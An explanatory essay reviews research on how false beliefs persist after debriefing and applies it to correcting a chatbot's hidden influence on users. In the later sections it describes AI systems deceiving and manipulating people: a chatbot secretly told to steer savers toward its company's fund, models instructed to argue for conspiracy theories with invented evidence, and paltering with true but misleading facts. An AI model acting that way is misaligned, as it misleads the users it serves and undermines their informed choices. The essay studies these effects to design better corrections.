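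The two experiments had 60 and 144 participants, all female students at high school or university. In the second, observers watched a participant receive her false result and then overheard her debriefing. They too kept their first impression of her ability. Since the observers had not succeeded or failed at anything themselves, Ross and colleagues concluded that hurt or flattered feelings did not explain why the impressions persisted.

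In these cases the researchers had used an outcome debriefing, which tells people only that the information they were given was false. Other participants received a process debriefing, which also explains that beliefs like these tend to survive correction, and how. Ross and colleagues report that this was generally enough to remove the false self-perceptions. This is encouraging because the researchers only had to add a warning about a mistake people were about to make.

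### Reasons that outlive the evidence

Ross and two colleagues thought that people look for an explanation when something surprises them, and that the explanation then no longer depends on what prompted it. A student who hears that she scored well at spotting fake notes may remember that friends confide in her. When she learns that the score was random, she still has that reason to think she is perceptive.

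Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested this in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, using a subject on which few students had strong views. They gave Stanford undergraduates short files on two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. The researchers had invented the files, making the successful man the greater risk-taker in half of them and the more cautious one in the other half.

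Seventy students took part in the first experiment. All except a control group wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Two thirds of the writers then learned that the researchers had made up the data, had assigned the two versions at random and did not know the true relationship. The debriefing weakened their beliefs only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

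The second experiment separated the effect of the false files from the effect of explaining them. Some students wrote an explanation before the debriefing, some were debriefed without writing one, and others wrote nothing and were not debriefed until the end. The table shows the remaining gaps between students who had read the two opposite versions. A perfect debriefing would reduce each gap to about zero.

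| Gap between students who had read opposite versions | No debriefing | Debriefing only | Explanation, then debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected difference in risky answers between good and bad firefighters, in percentage points | 111.4 | 53.5 | 74.3 |
| The same for five new test questions, in percentage points | 80.6 | 36.0 | 67.6 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (largest possible gap: 8) | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

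The residual effect is the share of a belief change that remains after debriefing, calculated by dividing each gap by the gap without debriefing. It was between 15% and 48% for students who wrote nothing and between 67% and 84% for those who had explained the relationship. So debriefing undid a good deal of the belief change, but much less of it among students who had explained the relationship.

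These percentages are rough. Only ten people read each version under each condition, and on the first measure the extra effect of explaining was not significant by itself. No group wrote an explanation without being debriefed. Writing might have strengthened the belief before the correction, and if so, the debriefing reduced the writers' belief by more than the table shows.

Anderson and colleagues interviewed the students afterwards and found that all of them could describe the debriefing accurately and none suspected it of being another trick, even though they had just learned that the experimenters had deceived them. This is evidence against the explanation that the students' beliefs survived because they did not believe the debriefing. The students thought it did not matter that the files were invented, because the relationship seemed true anyway. One student who had read the version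 favouring risk warned the researchers that the study would fail because it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although other students had come to believe that it was.

The students' written answers also fit the explanation. Some gave a general reason, for example that a good firefighter must brave danger to save people, or that a good firefighter weighs the risks before acting. Others only restated what was in the two files. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason held on to the belief more. In the second, the relationship was in the same direction but weaker and not significant.

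Anderson and colleagues concede that keeping such a belief is not always irrational. Worthless data may lead someone to think of a real cause, or to remember real evidence that she had overlooked, and she would be right to keep those. But chance determined whether a student came to believe that risk-taking makes firefighters better or worse. Both beliefs cannot be true, so at least one group must have ended up further from the truth.

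### Distraction, warnings and other tests

If people keep false beliefs because they have come up with reasons for them, then distracting them before they can do so should make a debriefing more effective. Miketta's review of the field, *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (2018), describes an experiment in which Fleming and Arrowood (1979) tested this. Between the false feedback and its retraction, some participants counted backwards from 200 in threes. They kept less of the false belief than participants who were not distracted. Participants asked to explain their performance kept more of it than those who only had time to think, and the more reasons people produced, the more of the belief they kept.

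This is good evidence that reasons matter, but other experiments suggest that they are not the whole cause. Among those that Miketta reviews, Carroll (1978) found that people who only imagined an outcome held on to it as much as people who explained it. Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that false information survived an immediate retraction, which left people no time to think it over, just as well as one that came five minutes later. But in the same research, information survived only if it included a cause for what had happened, so the time spent thinking may matter less than whether people have an explanation.

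Nestler (2010) found that asking people for a few explanations made the belief persist, whereas asking for many could eliminate that persistence. This is plausibly because people who struggle to find a tenth explanation take the difficulty as a sign that the case for the belief is weak.

In *The Transparency of Denial*, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) told some participants in advance that the feedback they would receive was false, and it still influenced what they believed. This is the most awkward problem for the theory that false beliefs survive because people build a case for them, since someone who knows from the start that a score is meaningless should have nothing to explain. Perhaps people have to take in a claim before they can reject it, and never quite reject it completely. The result suggests that telling people the truth beforehand is not enough by itself, which also bears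 on warnings given before AI persuasion.

Feelings may be part of the explanation after all. In experiments by Sherman and Kim (2002), which Miketta also describes, people learned that certain Chinese characters had pleasant or unpleasant meanings, and then that the real meanings were neutral. They remembered the corrected meanings but still preferred the characters that had started out pleasant. People with no personal stake can evidently keep a feeling after learning that its basis was false, which weakens the inference Ross and colleagues drew from their observers.

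These experiments support a modest version of the theory, in which coming up with reasons for a false belief makes it harder to remove, but people can keep such a belief without coming up with any.

False beliefs don't always survive in large numbers. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers planted memories of events that had never happened, and debriefing cut the share of participants who believed the event had happened from 52% to about 7%. The difference may be that researchers can tell participants an invented event never happened, while a student who learns that her score was random still doesn't know how perceptive she is.

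### Telling people that the test was fake

McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) suspected that people who learn that their score was false keep wondering what their real score was, and use the false one as a starting point for guessing. Their revised outcome debriefing therefore also tells people that the test was invalid and measured no ability, so there is no real score to guess.

McFarland and colleagues compared the revised debriefing with the two older ones in a replication of the suicide-note study. As in 1975, the standard outcome debriefing failed and the process debriefing did better. According to Miketta, the revised version worked best and was the only one that stopped participants from ruminating after the study. McFarland and colleagues thought it might also require less effort, because people do not have to watch for a bias in their own thinking and correct it.

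The revised debriefing's success is better established than the proposed explanation for it. People usually rely more on a starting point when they are distracted, yet Fleming and Arrowood's distracted participants kept less of the false belief. A simpler explanation may be that the revised debriefing discredits more of what people were relying on.

Most people, however, care little about whether they can spot a fake suicide note. In *Debriefed but still troubled*, Miketta and Friese (2019) tested whether debriefing would still work when the false feedback hurt. In six studies, they gave people false results about their intelligence, or about how attractive and likeable they were. In the first, students took a supposed intelligence test that they thought predicted academic success, and the experimenters led some of them to believe they had done badly. Half got the revised outcome debriefing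 before answering questions about their mood and self-esteem, and the others got it afterwards.

People who had received bad news felt worse than those who had not, and a debriefing did not eliminate the difference, even when it was delivered in person or people wrote an essay to restore their sense of worth. The emotional effects lasted two weeks and longer. But when Miketta and Friese pooled their studies, every kind of debriefing had helped somewhat. A long, thorough personal conversation, which they tried only in the sixth study, helped most. Milgram's two-minute debriefing was far shorter and less thorough.

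The same two researchers then studied exclusion. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024), each student played a four-minute online game of catch with two players controlled by a computer program. The program either gave the student a fair share of the throws or passed her the ball twice at the start and never again.

The debriefing explained all of this, and every participant had to confirm, before continuing, that she understood nobody had really excluded her. In the first study, with 85 students, the excluded players' negative mood was 0.85 standard deviations higher than the included players' before debriefing and 0.65 higher afterwards. The gap in positive mood went from 0.75 to 0.70. Neither change was distinguishable from chance, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. In a second study, with 92 students, unwanted aftereffects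 lasted more than a day.

This result alone does not establish belief perseverance. The players agreed that the exclusion was fake but still felt bad, which suggests that the dehoaxing worked and the desensitising did not. Moods also take time to lift, and the players reported theirs right after reading the debriefing. Miketta and Friese mention earlier evidence that the game can hurt just as much when people know beforehand that they are playing against a computer. If so, the hurt did not depend on believing the exclusion was real, and correcting that belief could not have been enough to relieve it.

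Researchers have relied on that correction anyway. More than 200 published studies have used the ball game. Miketta and Friese reviewed 39 from 2021, and none reported whether its debriefing had worked.

### Building the opposite case

Anderson and colleagues suggested asking people, after the debriefing, to explain why the opposite might be true. Their theory is that a false belief persists because people have reasons for it, so coming up with opposing reasons should weaken it.

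In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) compared this remedy with two others among 251 people who had read false information and then its retraction. One group wrote their own explanations for an alternative claim. Another learned about belief perseverance, which is close to a process debriefing. Both methods had medium-sized effects. Counter-speech, in which somebody else supplies the opposing case, had a very large effect. It also requires less effort from the person who was misled than writing explanations does, but more from whoever is correcting her.

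Nestler's experiments are consistent with this. He found that asking people for a few reasons against a belief could weaken it, while asking for many could leave it intact. People who struggle to think of many reasons may conclude that the case against the belief is weak. A researcher who supplies the arguments avoids this risk.

### What to expect after a conversation with a chatbot

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so applying them to AI is an inference. The closest parallel is a user who has built up reasons for a belief during a conversation. Suppose a company secretly tells its chatbot to favour the company's own fund, and a woman asks the chatbot where to put her savings. The chatbot asks what she wants from an investment. She says that she hates checking prices and won't need the money for twenty years, and the chatbot explains how well the fund suits someone like her.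 A month later, the company admits that it gave the instruction.

She can easily discard what the chatbot told her about the fund's past returns. But she still dislikes checking prices, and that still seems like a reason to choose the same fund. Going by the firefighter experiment, she should keep more of her preference than if she had read the same claims in an advertisement, because she helped build the case. The experiment also suggests that she could believe every word of the company's admission and still consider it irrelevant to her decision. By the same reasoning, a hidden argument of a sentence or two, like those in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, should have less effect after a debriefing.

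The comparison is imperfect because the firefighter files were entirely invented, so the students had no good evidence to keep, while the saver's reasons are partly sound. It may be sensible for her to stay in the fund, but the chatbot drew out only the reasons on one side. An operator should therefore judge its disclosure by whether she would now choose as she would have after a fair conversation, not by whether she changes her mind.

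A bare notice that the chatbot had a hidden instruction resembles an outcome debriefing, the weakest kind in these experiments. A better notice would warn her that the reasons she gave may still feel convincing, then present the arguments for other funds, which the chatbot left out. The transcript would help because it records which arguments came from her and which from the chatbot.

To test the prediction, researchers could have a chatbot argue for a randomly chosen side of an unfamiliar question, ask only half of the users to put the reasons in their own words, and then tell all of them that the chatbot had been instructed to argue for that side. If the users who had restated the reasons did not keep more of their change in opinion than the others, the parallel with the firefighter experiment would be in doubt.

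## What makes a correction work

Researchers who test debriefings reach very different verdicts on them, partly because they measure success in different ways. The residual effect, already used for the firefighter experiment, puts many of the results on one scale:

*residual effect = (belief after debriefing − baseline) ÷ (belief after exposure − baseline)*

The baseline is what people would have believed without the false information. Researchers estimate it by asking the same people beforehand, or by asking similar people who never saw the information. A residual effect of 100% means the debriefing achieved nothing, and 0% means it undid the whole change. A negative figure means people ended up further from the false claim than they started.

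### How much a standard debriefing leaves behind

In spring 2022, Clayton, Porter and colleagues repeated two well-known misinformation experiments, one about COVID-19 vaccines and one about election fraud, with 1,827 people recruited online (*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, 2024). One group saw the false claims and answered questions straight away. Another saw the claims, read a standard debriefing and then answered. A third saw harmless content instead, and its answers served as the baseline.

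Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points above the baseline in the group that answered straight away and 8.4 points above it in the group that read the debriefing first. About 59% of the effect (8.4 ÷ 14.3) therefore remained after the debriefing.

This figure is imprecise because the 5.9-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Its margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the debriefing may have done nothing or may have removed most of the effect. The evidence is clearer that some of the effect remained, because the debriefed group was still significantly more hesitant than people who had never seen the claims.

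The formula stops working when the false information barely changes anyone's mind, because it then divides by a number close to zero. This happened in the election experiment, where the claims had no detectable effect on the full sample. The debriefing failed on several measures among Republicans, who already tended to trust elections less.

Clayton and colleagues also tried the standard debriefing on 1,739 people who had read non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. It worked more consistently there, probably because few people have strong views about such myths. If the same holds for AI, a company should find it easier to correct what its chatbot said about a sponsored novel than what it said about a vaccine.

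### Naming the error

In a standard debriefing, researchers may tell participants only that the study contained some false information, without saying which parts were false. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus tested how much difference naming the error makes. They showed students a 45-second video in which a woman in a grey jacket shouts at a man and a thief takes a wallet from his bag. A memory test then included two misleading questions, one mentioning the woman's "red jacket" and the other a stolen camera. At the end, the students had to say what colour the jacket was and what the thief took.

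In the first experiment, with 373 students, a research assistant read the misled students a typical debriefing, which told them the study had contained misinformation and explained why. About five days later, 75% of those who had accepted the red jacket still did, as did 63% of those who had accepted the camera. They were less confident, so the debriefing may have had some effect.

The second experiment, with 439 students, compared no debriefing, the typical debriefing, and an enhanced one. The enhanced version explained how memory errors happen, reassured students that such errors are normal, and described how they can lead witnesses to identify the wrong person. It also named one of the two errors, the camera. The table shows how many of the students who had at first accepted an error still gave the false answer about eight days later.

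| False answer | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red jacket (no debriefing named it) | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Stolen camera (only the enhanced debriefing named it) | 76% | 65% | 18% |

The remaining 18% is not far above the 10% of students in the same group who did not choose the camera at first but did a week later. The enhanced debriefing thus removed almost all of the error about the camera, which it named. Its explanation of how memory goes wrong, which resembles a process debriefing, did not noticeably reduce the error about the jacket, which it did not name.

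This is good evidence for specific correction, though it rests on a single pair of details. Greenspan and Loftus did not run a version that named the jacket instead of the camera, and a stolen object may be easier to correct than a colour. They also did not test whether naming the camera in the typical debriefing would have been enough. Some students may also have been remembering the debriefing rather than the video, though that hardly matters for someone who only needs the right answer.

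Naming the error helped even students who had never accepted it. Their confidence in their answers about the theft rose from 3.37 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. A company might therefore send a specific correction to everyone who received a false claim from its chatbot, without working out who believed it.

### Clicking "I affirm"

Clayton and colleagues first tried debriefing people sooner, which helped Democrats but made no difference in the sample as a whole. Their improved debriefing combined early timing with a detailed fact-check. Participants also had to click "I affirm" next to a statement that they knew they had seen false information for the purposes of the research. A second sentence repeated the specific correction, for example, "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab."

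They tested this on 2,789 people and then on another 1,983. Both times, it made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 1.25, which is very large for a short text. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

It is doubtful whether all of this was a change of belief. Participants who rated the claim after the debriefing had just affirmed a sentence denying it. Someone who still believed the claim might not want to contradict herself a minute later, or might give the answer the researchers obviously wanted. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether people changed their minds sincerely and durably. They also tested the fact-check and the button together, so their results don't show how much the button contributed. Researchers could find out by giving only half of the participants the button and then asking everyone about the claim a week later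 in a seemingly unrelated survey.

Until someone does this, companies should be wary of copying the button. Making users click to acknowledge a disclosure would give a company a record that they had seen it, but not evidence that they had stopped believing what the chatbot told them.

### Two more encouraging results

In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 people they had recruited through an Irish news site in May 2020. Each person had read two of four fake stories about COVID-19, mixed in with true ones. One said that the programmers behind the national contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing personal data. The debriefing showed people their two fake stories again, explained that the researchers had made them up, and added a true statement about each subject.

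A week later, people claimed to remember 7.25% of the fake stories as real events, down from 12%. Their average rating of how true the stories were fell from 28.93 to 20.60 out of 100. Having read a fake story did not make them more likely to plan to act on it, for instance by refusing the app.

Greene and Murphy thought it would be wrong to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so they debriefed every participant. Without an undebriefed group, nobody can calculate a residual effect or say how much people would have forgotten anyway. At the follow-up, participants also gave low ratings to fake stories they were reading for the first time. They knew from the week before that these researchers made things up, so some of the improvement was probably due to general suspicion.

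Comparing old and new stories gives a better idea of what the correction did. For the vaccine story, 7.13% of those who had read it the week before claimed to remember the event from somewhere other than the study, compared with 2.06% of those seeing it for the first time. But on average people rated the stories they had read before as slightly less true than the new ones (18.88 against 22.06). So exposure affected what people remembered, but the correction seems to have kept it from making them believe the stories more.

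The contact-tracing story was harder to correct. Even after a second debriefing, 11.5% of participants said they both remembered the event and believed it had happened. About 28% had believed the story to begin with, compared with fewer than 10% for each of the others.

*Unringing the bell* tested the correction of a more personal false belief. Researchers told 123 people that they had got lost in a shopping centre at age five, using details supplied by a relative, usually the person's mother. After a written survey and two interviews, about two thirds said they remembered the event or at least believed it had happened. The interviewer then explained slowly, over a video call, that the research team, not the relative, had invented it.

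The share who remembered or believed the event fell to 14% immediately and was 12% among the 101 people who answered a survey three days later. If nobody had believed it beforehand, about a fifth of the effect remained at both points. The baseline may have been above zero, because the only two people who still both remembered and believed the event after three days seem to have got lost on some other occasion.

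Here too, participants lost their belief in the event faster than their memory of it. Before the debriefing, 13.8% reported a memory of the event. Immediately afterwards 11% still did, but most of them no longer believed it had happened. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory. A common example is an adult who can still picture Santa Claus coming down the chimney. Leaving people with such memories is fairly harmless, since people act mainly on what they believe.

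The memories that lasted tended to be clearer and more detailed. One participant said they still felt that the event was real because "we've spent so much time talking about this memory".

### Why the verdicts differ

The studies used different tests of whether a correction worked. Clayton and colleagues compared debriefed people with people who had never seen the false claims. Greene and Murphy compared people's belief in the stories with their belief a week earlier, which is an easier test to pass because forgetting also lowers belief. By the stricter test, the memories of Greene and Murphy's participants had not fully recovered either.

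The debriefings also differed. In both of the encouraging studies, researchers told people exactly which story was false and where it had come from. The typical debriefing that Greenspan and Loftus used did neither. Greenspan and Loftus found both success and failure among the same students after the same delay, so specificity is the best-supported explanation. In its consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association also says that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. Tone seems to matter much less, since rude and friendly corrections worked about equally well.

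How well a correction works also depends on the kind of belief. Most people accept that a childhood event never happened once the researchers say they invented it. But vaccine hesitancy is an attitude with many sources, so someone can accept that one claim was false and still feel uneasy about the injection. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes that people also need another explanation to replace the one a correction removes. A debriefing does not provide one if it only tells people that the claim was false.

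Delay does not explain the disagreement, because Clayton and colleagues' standard debriefing failed within minutes, while the enhanced debriefing from Greenspan and Loftus still worked after eight days.

A company that wants to correct its chatbot's influence should therefore have the most success with specific false claims that it can list. A general slant on a political subject will be harder to correct, because there may be no single sentence the company could withdraw to change how people feel.

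### Correcting a chatbot's case for a conspiracy

In all of these studies, people or written materials did the misleading. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested whether a correction can undo false beliefs that a chatbot has created. They ran four online studies with 3,996 American adults in total, using this procedure:

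1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. Participants typically sent four or five messages.
3. Participants rated the theory again.
4. Those who had heard the case for the theory read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or invented information. They had to affirm that they understood this.
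5. They then had a second conversation, in which another chatbot identified the false claims from the first one and rebutted each of them. Afterwards they rated the theory a third time.

Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points among people who heard the case for their theory. One participant who had been 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour finished the conversation 99% sure. The notice and the corrective conversation then reduced average belief by 17.7 points, leaving people almost 6 points below where they had started, a residual effect of about −40%. The figures do not add up exactly, apparently because Costello and colleagues adjusted only the 13.7-point rise for differences in starting belief.

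Study 2 repeated this with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell to 3.2 points below its starting level, a residual effect of about −27%. In both studies, the chatbot was about as good at arguing for a theory as against it.

These results are much better than any standard debriefing has achieved, possibly because the correction addressed what the chatbot had told each person, came immediately, and let people argue back. Costello and colleagues measured belief only after both the notice and the conversation, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Participants had also just affirmed that they had probably seen false claims, which raises the same doubt as Clayton and colleagues' button. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people in online experiments seldom change their answers to suit the researchers, but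 participants in those studies did not have to affirm anything first.

A negative residual effect is welcome when the belief is that the moon landing was a hoax, but it would be less welcome on a disputed question. If a company discovered that its chatbot had secretly argued for a basic income, and a corrective conversation left users more opposed to the policy than they were at first, the company would have replaced one unrequested influence with another. A correction on a political subject should be designed to leave a residual effect near zero.

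### Keeping the true beliefs

A correction could also work by making people distrust everything the first chatbot said, but they would then lose their accurate beliefs along with the false ones. Study 4 addressed this by giving the corrective conversation to everyone, including people who had heard the case against their theory. Each of the 1,272 participants talked to one of four newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence for either side, so even a chatbot arguing for the truth might say false things that needed correcting.

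The correction again reversed the effect of arguments for a conspiracy but preserved the effect of arguments against one. People gave up false beliefs without returning to the theories a chatbot had just talked them out of. This suggests that a correction can remove bad evidence for a sound conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place.

Another possible explanation for both results is that the correcting model was disposed to reject conspiracy theories and moved everyone toward that position. Real conspiracies, such as Watergate, would provide a better test. If a chatbot used a mixture of real and invented evidence to argue that Watergate happened, a good correction would retract the invented evidence and leave people convinced that the conspiracy took place.

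Study 4 also gives some idea of how far the influence might spread before a correction arrives. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the first conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The models that promoted conspiracies raised the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory by 4 to 9 percentage points, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Arguments against the theories reduced that share by 23.9 points. People were apparently more cautious about repeating a theory than about believing it. This is fortunate because a company can send a correction to its users but not to everyone who has read their posts.

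GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points in this group. The other three models complied 88% to 97% of the time.

### The corrector was not confessing

In these studies, the correction came from a new copy of GPT-4o that had no part in the first conversation. The researchers gave it the full transcript and the first chatbot's secret instructions, and told it to find and rebut the false claims. In Study 4, the corrector was still GPT-4o, even though the persuading chatbots were newer models from four different companies. No chatbot admitted its own deception, so the studies aren't evidence that a chatbot can deceive someone, admit it and repair the damage.

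The corrector did not have to notice that it had misled anyone, remember how, or be willing to say so. A model reporting on its own influence would have to do all three. A company that had written a hidden instruction could copy the researchers' arrangement by giving the corrector that instruction. If the slant came from training, the company would have no instruction to give, and the corrector might share the slant.

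The correction also came within minutes. The participants had not yet repeated the theory to friends or made any decisions based on it, and the researchers did not contact them again. The experiments are good evidence that a well-informed corrector can undo a chatbot's influence immediately, but they don't show whether one could do so a month later.

There is some evidence that a chatbot can effectively correct its own mistakes. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that belief in a chatbot's error fell by an average of 2.79 points when the chatbot corrected itself, 3.00 when an expert did and 2.61 when a webpage did. But admitting a mistake is different from admitting a deception, and the researchers had arranged for the chatbot to make the correction.

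### True statements that mislead

A correction that only rebuts false claims can miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Costello and colleagues ran into this problem in Study 3, when they tried to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracies by telling it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. All 818 participants talked to a model with this instruction.

The instruction helped considerably. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for the conspiracy, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect in Study 2. The instruction did not make the model worse at arguing against conspiracies.

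But 64% is high for a model that was supposed to tell the truth. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, since the model could still select suggestive facts, leave out context and combine true statements to imply something false. For example, a chatbot could make an unrelated plot sound likely by truthfully describing the CIA's secret drug experiments of the 1950s and 1960s.

Accurate claims also accounted for much of the rise in belief in the other studies. A second AI system with internet access checked the chatbots' claims and found that most of those made in favour of conspiracies were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. In Study 4, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims for the conspiracies were false, compared with 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's, yet Claude raised belief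 by more (23.2 points against 16.1).

The corrector's success in Study 1 is a little surprising, because its task was to rebut false claims and only about a quarter of the claims supporting the conspiracy got a low accuracy score. Perhaps the case for the conspiracy depended on the low-scoring claims, or perhaps the corrector also supplied missing context without being told to. A company should not rely on either possibility, and should instruct the corrector to look for one-sided selection as well as falsehoods. In the CIA example, the corrector would confirm that the experiments happened and explain why they are not evidence for the new plot.

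### Facts do most of the work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated which parts of an AI conversation change people's minds. An AI system argued against conspiracy theories that participants already believed with an average confidence of about 80 out of 100. The first experiment, with 1,290 people in total, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table gives the main versions.

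| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that made a clear difference. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may matter a little. People changed their minds by a similar amount whether or not they knew what the AI was trying to do, which is encouraging for any correction that is open about its purpose.

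In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points. A full conversation reduced it by 14.6, and a conversation about something unrelated by 1.4. After adjusting for starting differences, Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimate that the message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, although the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 101%.

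This is useful because few users would agree to a second conversation just to hear what was wrong with the first. A company could instead use the transcript to write each affected user a message that answers the claims they heard and the reasons they gave. However, these participants already held their beliefs before the study, so it is an assumption that the same approach works on beliefs that a chatbot created. Siebert and Siebert's experiment makes the assumption more plausible, because people there gave up a recently acquired belief after counter-speech from somebody else.

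### How long corrections last

Some corrections last for months. In their earlier paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation reduced belief in a conspiracy by about 20% and the effect was still there two months later. Greene and Murphy describe a fake-news study in which people returned six months after a specific debriefing. They were less likely than newcomers to misremember a fake story they had already seen. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) notes that when researchers tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, the improvement was still detectable after two weeks.

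Other corrections partly wear off. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports that people's belief in false headlines fell after a correction and rose somewhat by a later test, though it stayed below belief in uncorrected headlines. *Unringing the bell* summarises an experiment in which Oeberst and colleagues used strong suggestion to implant false memories of childhood events, then helped participants recognise how false memories form and fully debriefed them. A year later, about a quarter still remembered the events or accepted that they had happened.

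People may forget a correction sooner than the claim it corrects. Greene and Murphy looked for this in people's plans to get vaccinated, use the app or change their diet, and did not find it after a week. But belief in the claims returned in the headline experiments, which is a reason to check again later, especially since a correction can look complete on the day it is given.

The evidence that corrections from AI conversations last is thinner than the two-month result might suggest, because that result concerns beliefs people had formed before they talked to the AI. For beliefs that a chatbot had just created, Costello and colleagues' experiments did not follow participants past the day of the correction. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* calls the durability of conversational AI corrections untested, which is too sweeping given the two-month result.

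In the headline experiments, corrections lasted best when they stated both the false detail and the true one. A company correcting a chatbot's hidden slant could quote what the chatbot said next to an accurate version. It could also keep the correction beside the original answer in the user's chat history, so that anyone who goes back to the claim also sees what was wrong with it.

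## What disclosure does to trust

A company that admits its chatbot misled people can expect to lose some of their trust, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. But losing trust is not always harmful, because people may have trusted the chatbot too much.

After the disclosure, the woman whose chatbot secretly favoured the company's own investment fund may lose trust in that chatbot and the company behind it. She may also lose trust in AI assistants in general, much as a deceived student might come to distrust all psychologists. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable something is, so her trust can become better warranted as it falls. If she stops taking this chatbot's word about funds, she is better off, and that may be the purpose of telling her. But if she also stops believing an honest assistant from another company, she loses something useful, and that company is harmed by a deception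 it had no part in.

Deception may have created some of the trust that disclosure removes. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, a misleading chatbot gained people's trust.

### How deceived participants feel about research

The most reassuring evidence comes from Smith and Richardson (1983), who surveyed 464 undergraduates at the end of a term in which they had taken part in psychology experiments, in *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research*. Students who had been in deceptive experiments rated their experience more positively than those who had not. Among students who felt an experiment had harmed them, a good debriefing seemed to remove the ill effects.

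Because this was a survey, its results may simply reflect that the deceptive experiments were more entertaining. The students also judged the debriefings, and those who left in a good mood may have judged them kindly. A reply to a critic, *On Deceiving Ourselves About Deception. Reply to Rubin*, explains that the survey covered students' overall impression of all the research they had taken part in, not the effects of particular deceptions. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what students thought of the researchers who had lied to them.

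Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013), in *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, examined misleading instructions, false feedback and unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter. Only the unprofessional behaviour damaged participants' mood and their trust in psychological researchers. People apparently forgive deception in a well-run study more easily than being treated badly. If the same is true of companies, a careless or evasive disclosure could damage trust more than the deception itself. The finding on mood is hard to reconcile with the lasting hurt that Miketta and Friese found, though perhaps their false feedback was more personal and hurtful.

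Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* reviews the older research on whether participants resent deception and finds evidence on both sides. In one 1983 experiment, only the deceived participants called the study worthless, were annoyed by it and would not recommend it to a friend. In another, deceived participants were more depressed, hostile and anxious than others, yet they did not avoid later research or doubt its scientific value.

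Hertwig and Ortmann also point out that people who expect to be lied to may not mind when it happens. This complicates the reassuring results, since a student may shrug off a deception because she never trusted psychologists much. Similarly, a company whose users took its disclosure calmly could mistake their low expectations for forgiveness.

### Suspicion and who pays for it

A participant can enjoy an experiment and still stop believing what experimenters tell her. Hertwig and Ortmann found 14 studies that compared suspicious and unsuspicious participants in experiments on conformity, the tendency to go along with a group. In ten, suspicious participants conformed less, and the effect was medium to large where it could be calculated. The other four showed no significant difference.

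Researchers usually identified the suspicious participants by asking them afterwards, which is a weak method. Independent-minded people may be both harder to sway and quicker to suspect a trick, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. People also hide what they know. In two experiments, a confederate told participants about the study beforehand, and none admitted this when the researchers asked at the end. The Association for Psychological Science's *Suspicion Probes* reports that researchers still lack the tools to measure the full effect of suspicion.

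Suspicion can extend to people who have deceived nobody, as in an incident Hertwig and Ortmann describe. During a mock jury experiment in the 1980s, one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five later said they had wondered whether it was genuine, and two looked around for hidden observers while they helped. The only person who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course.

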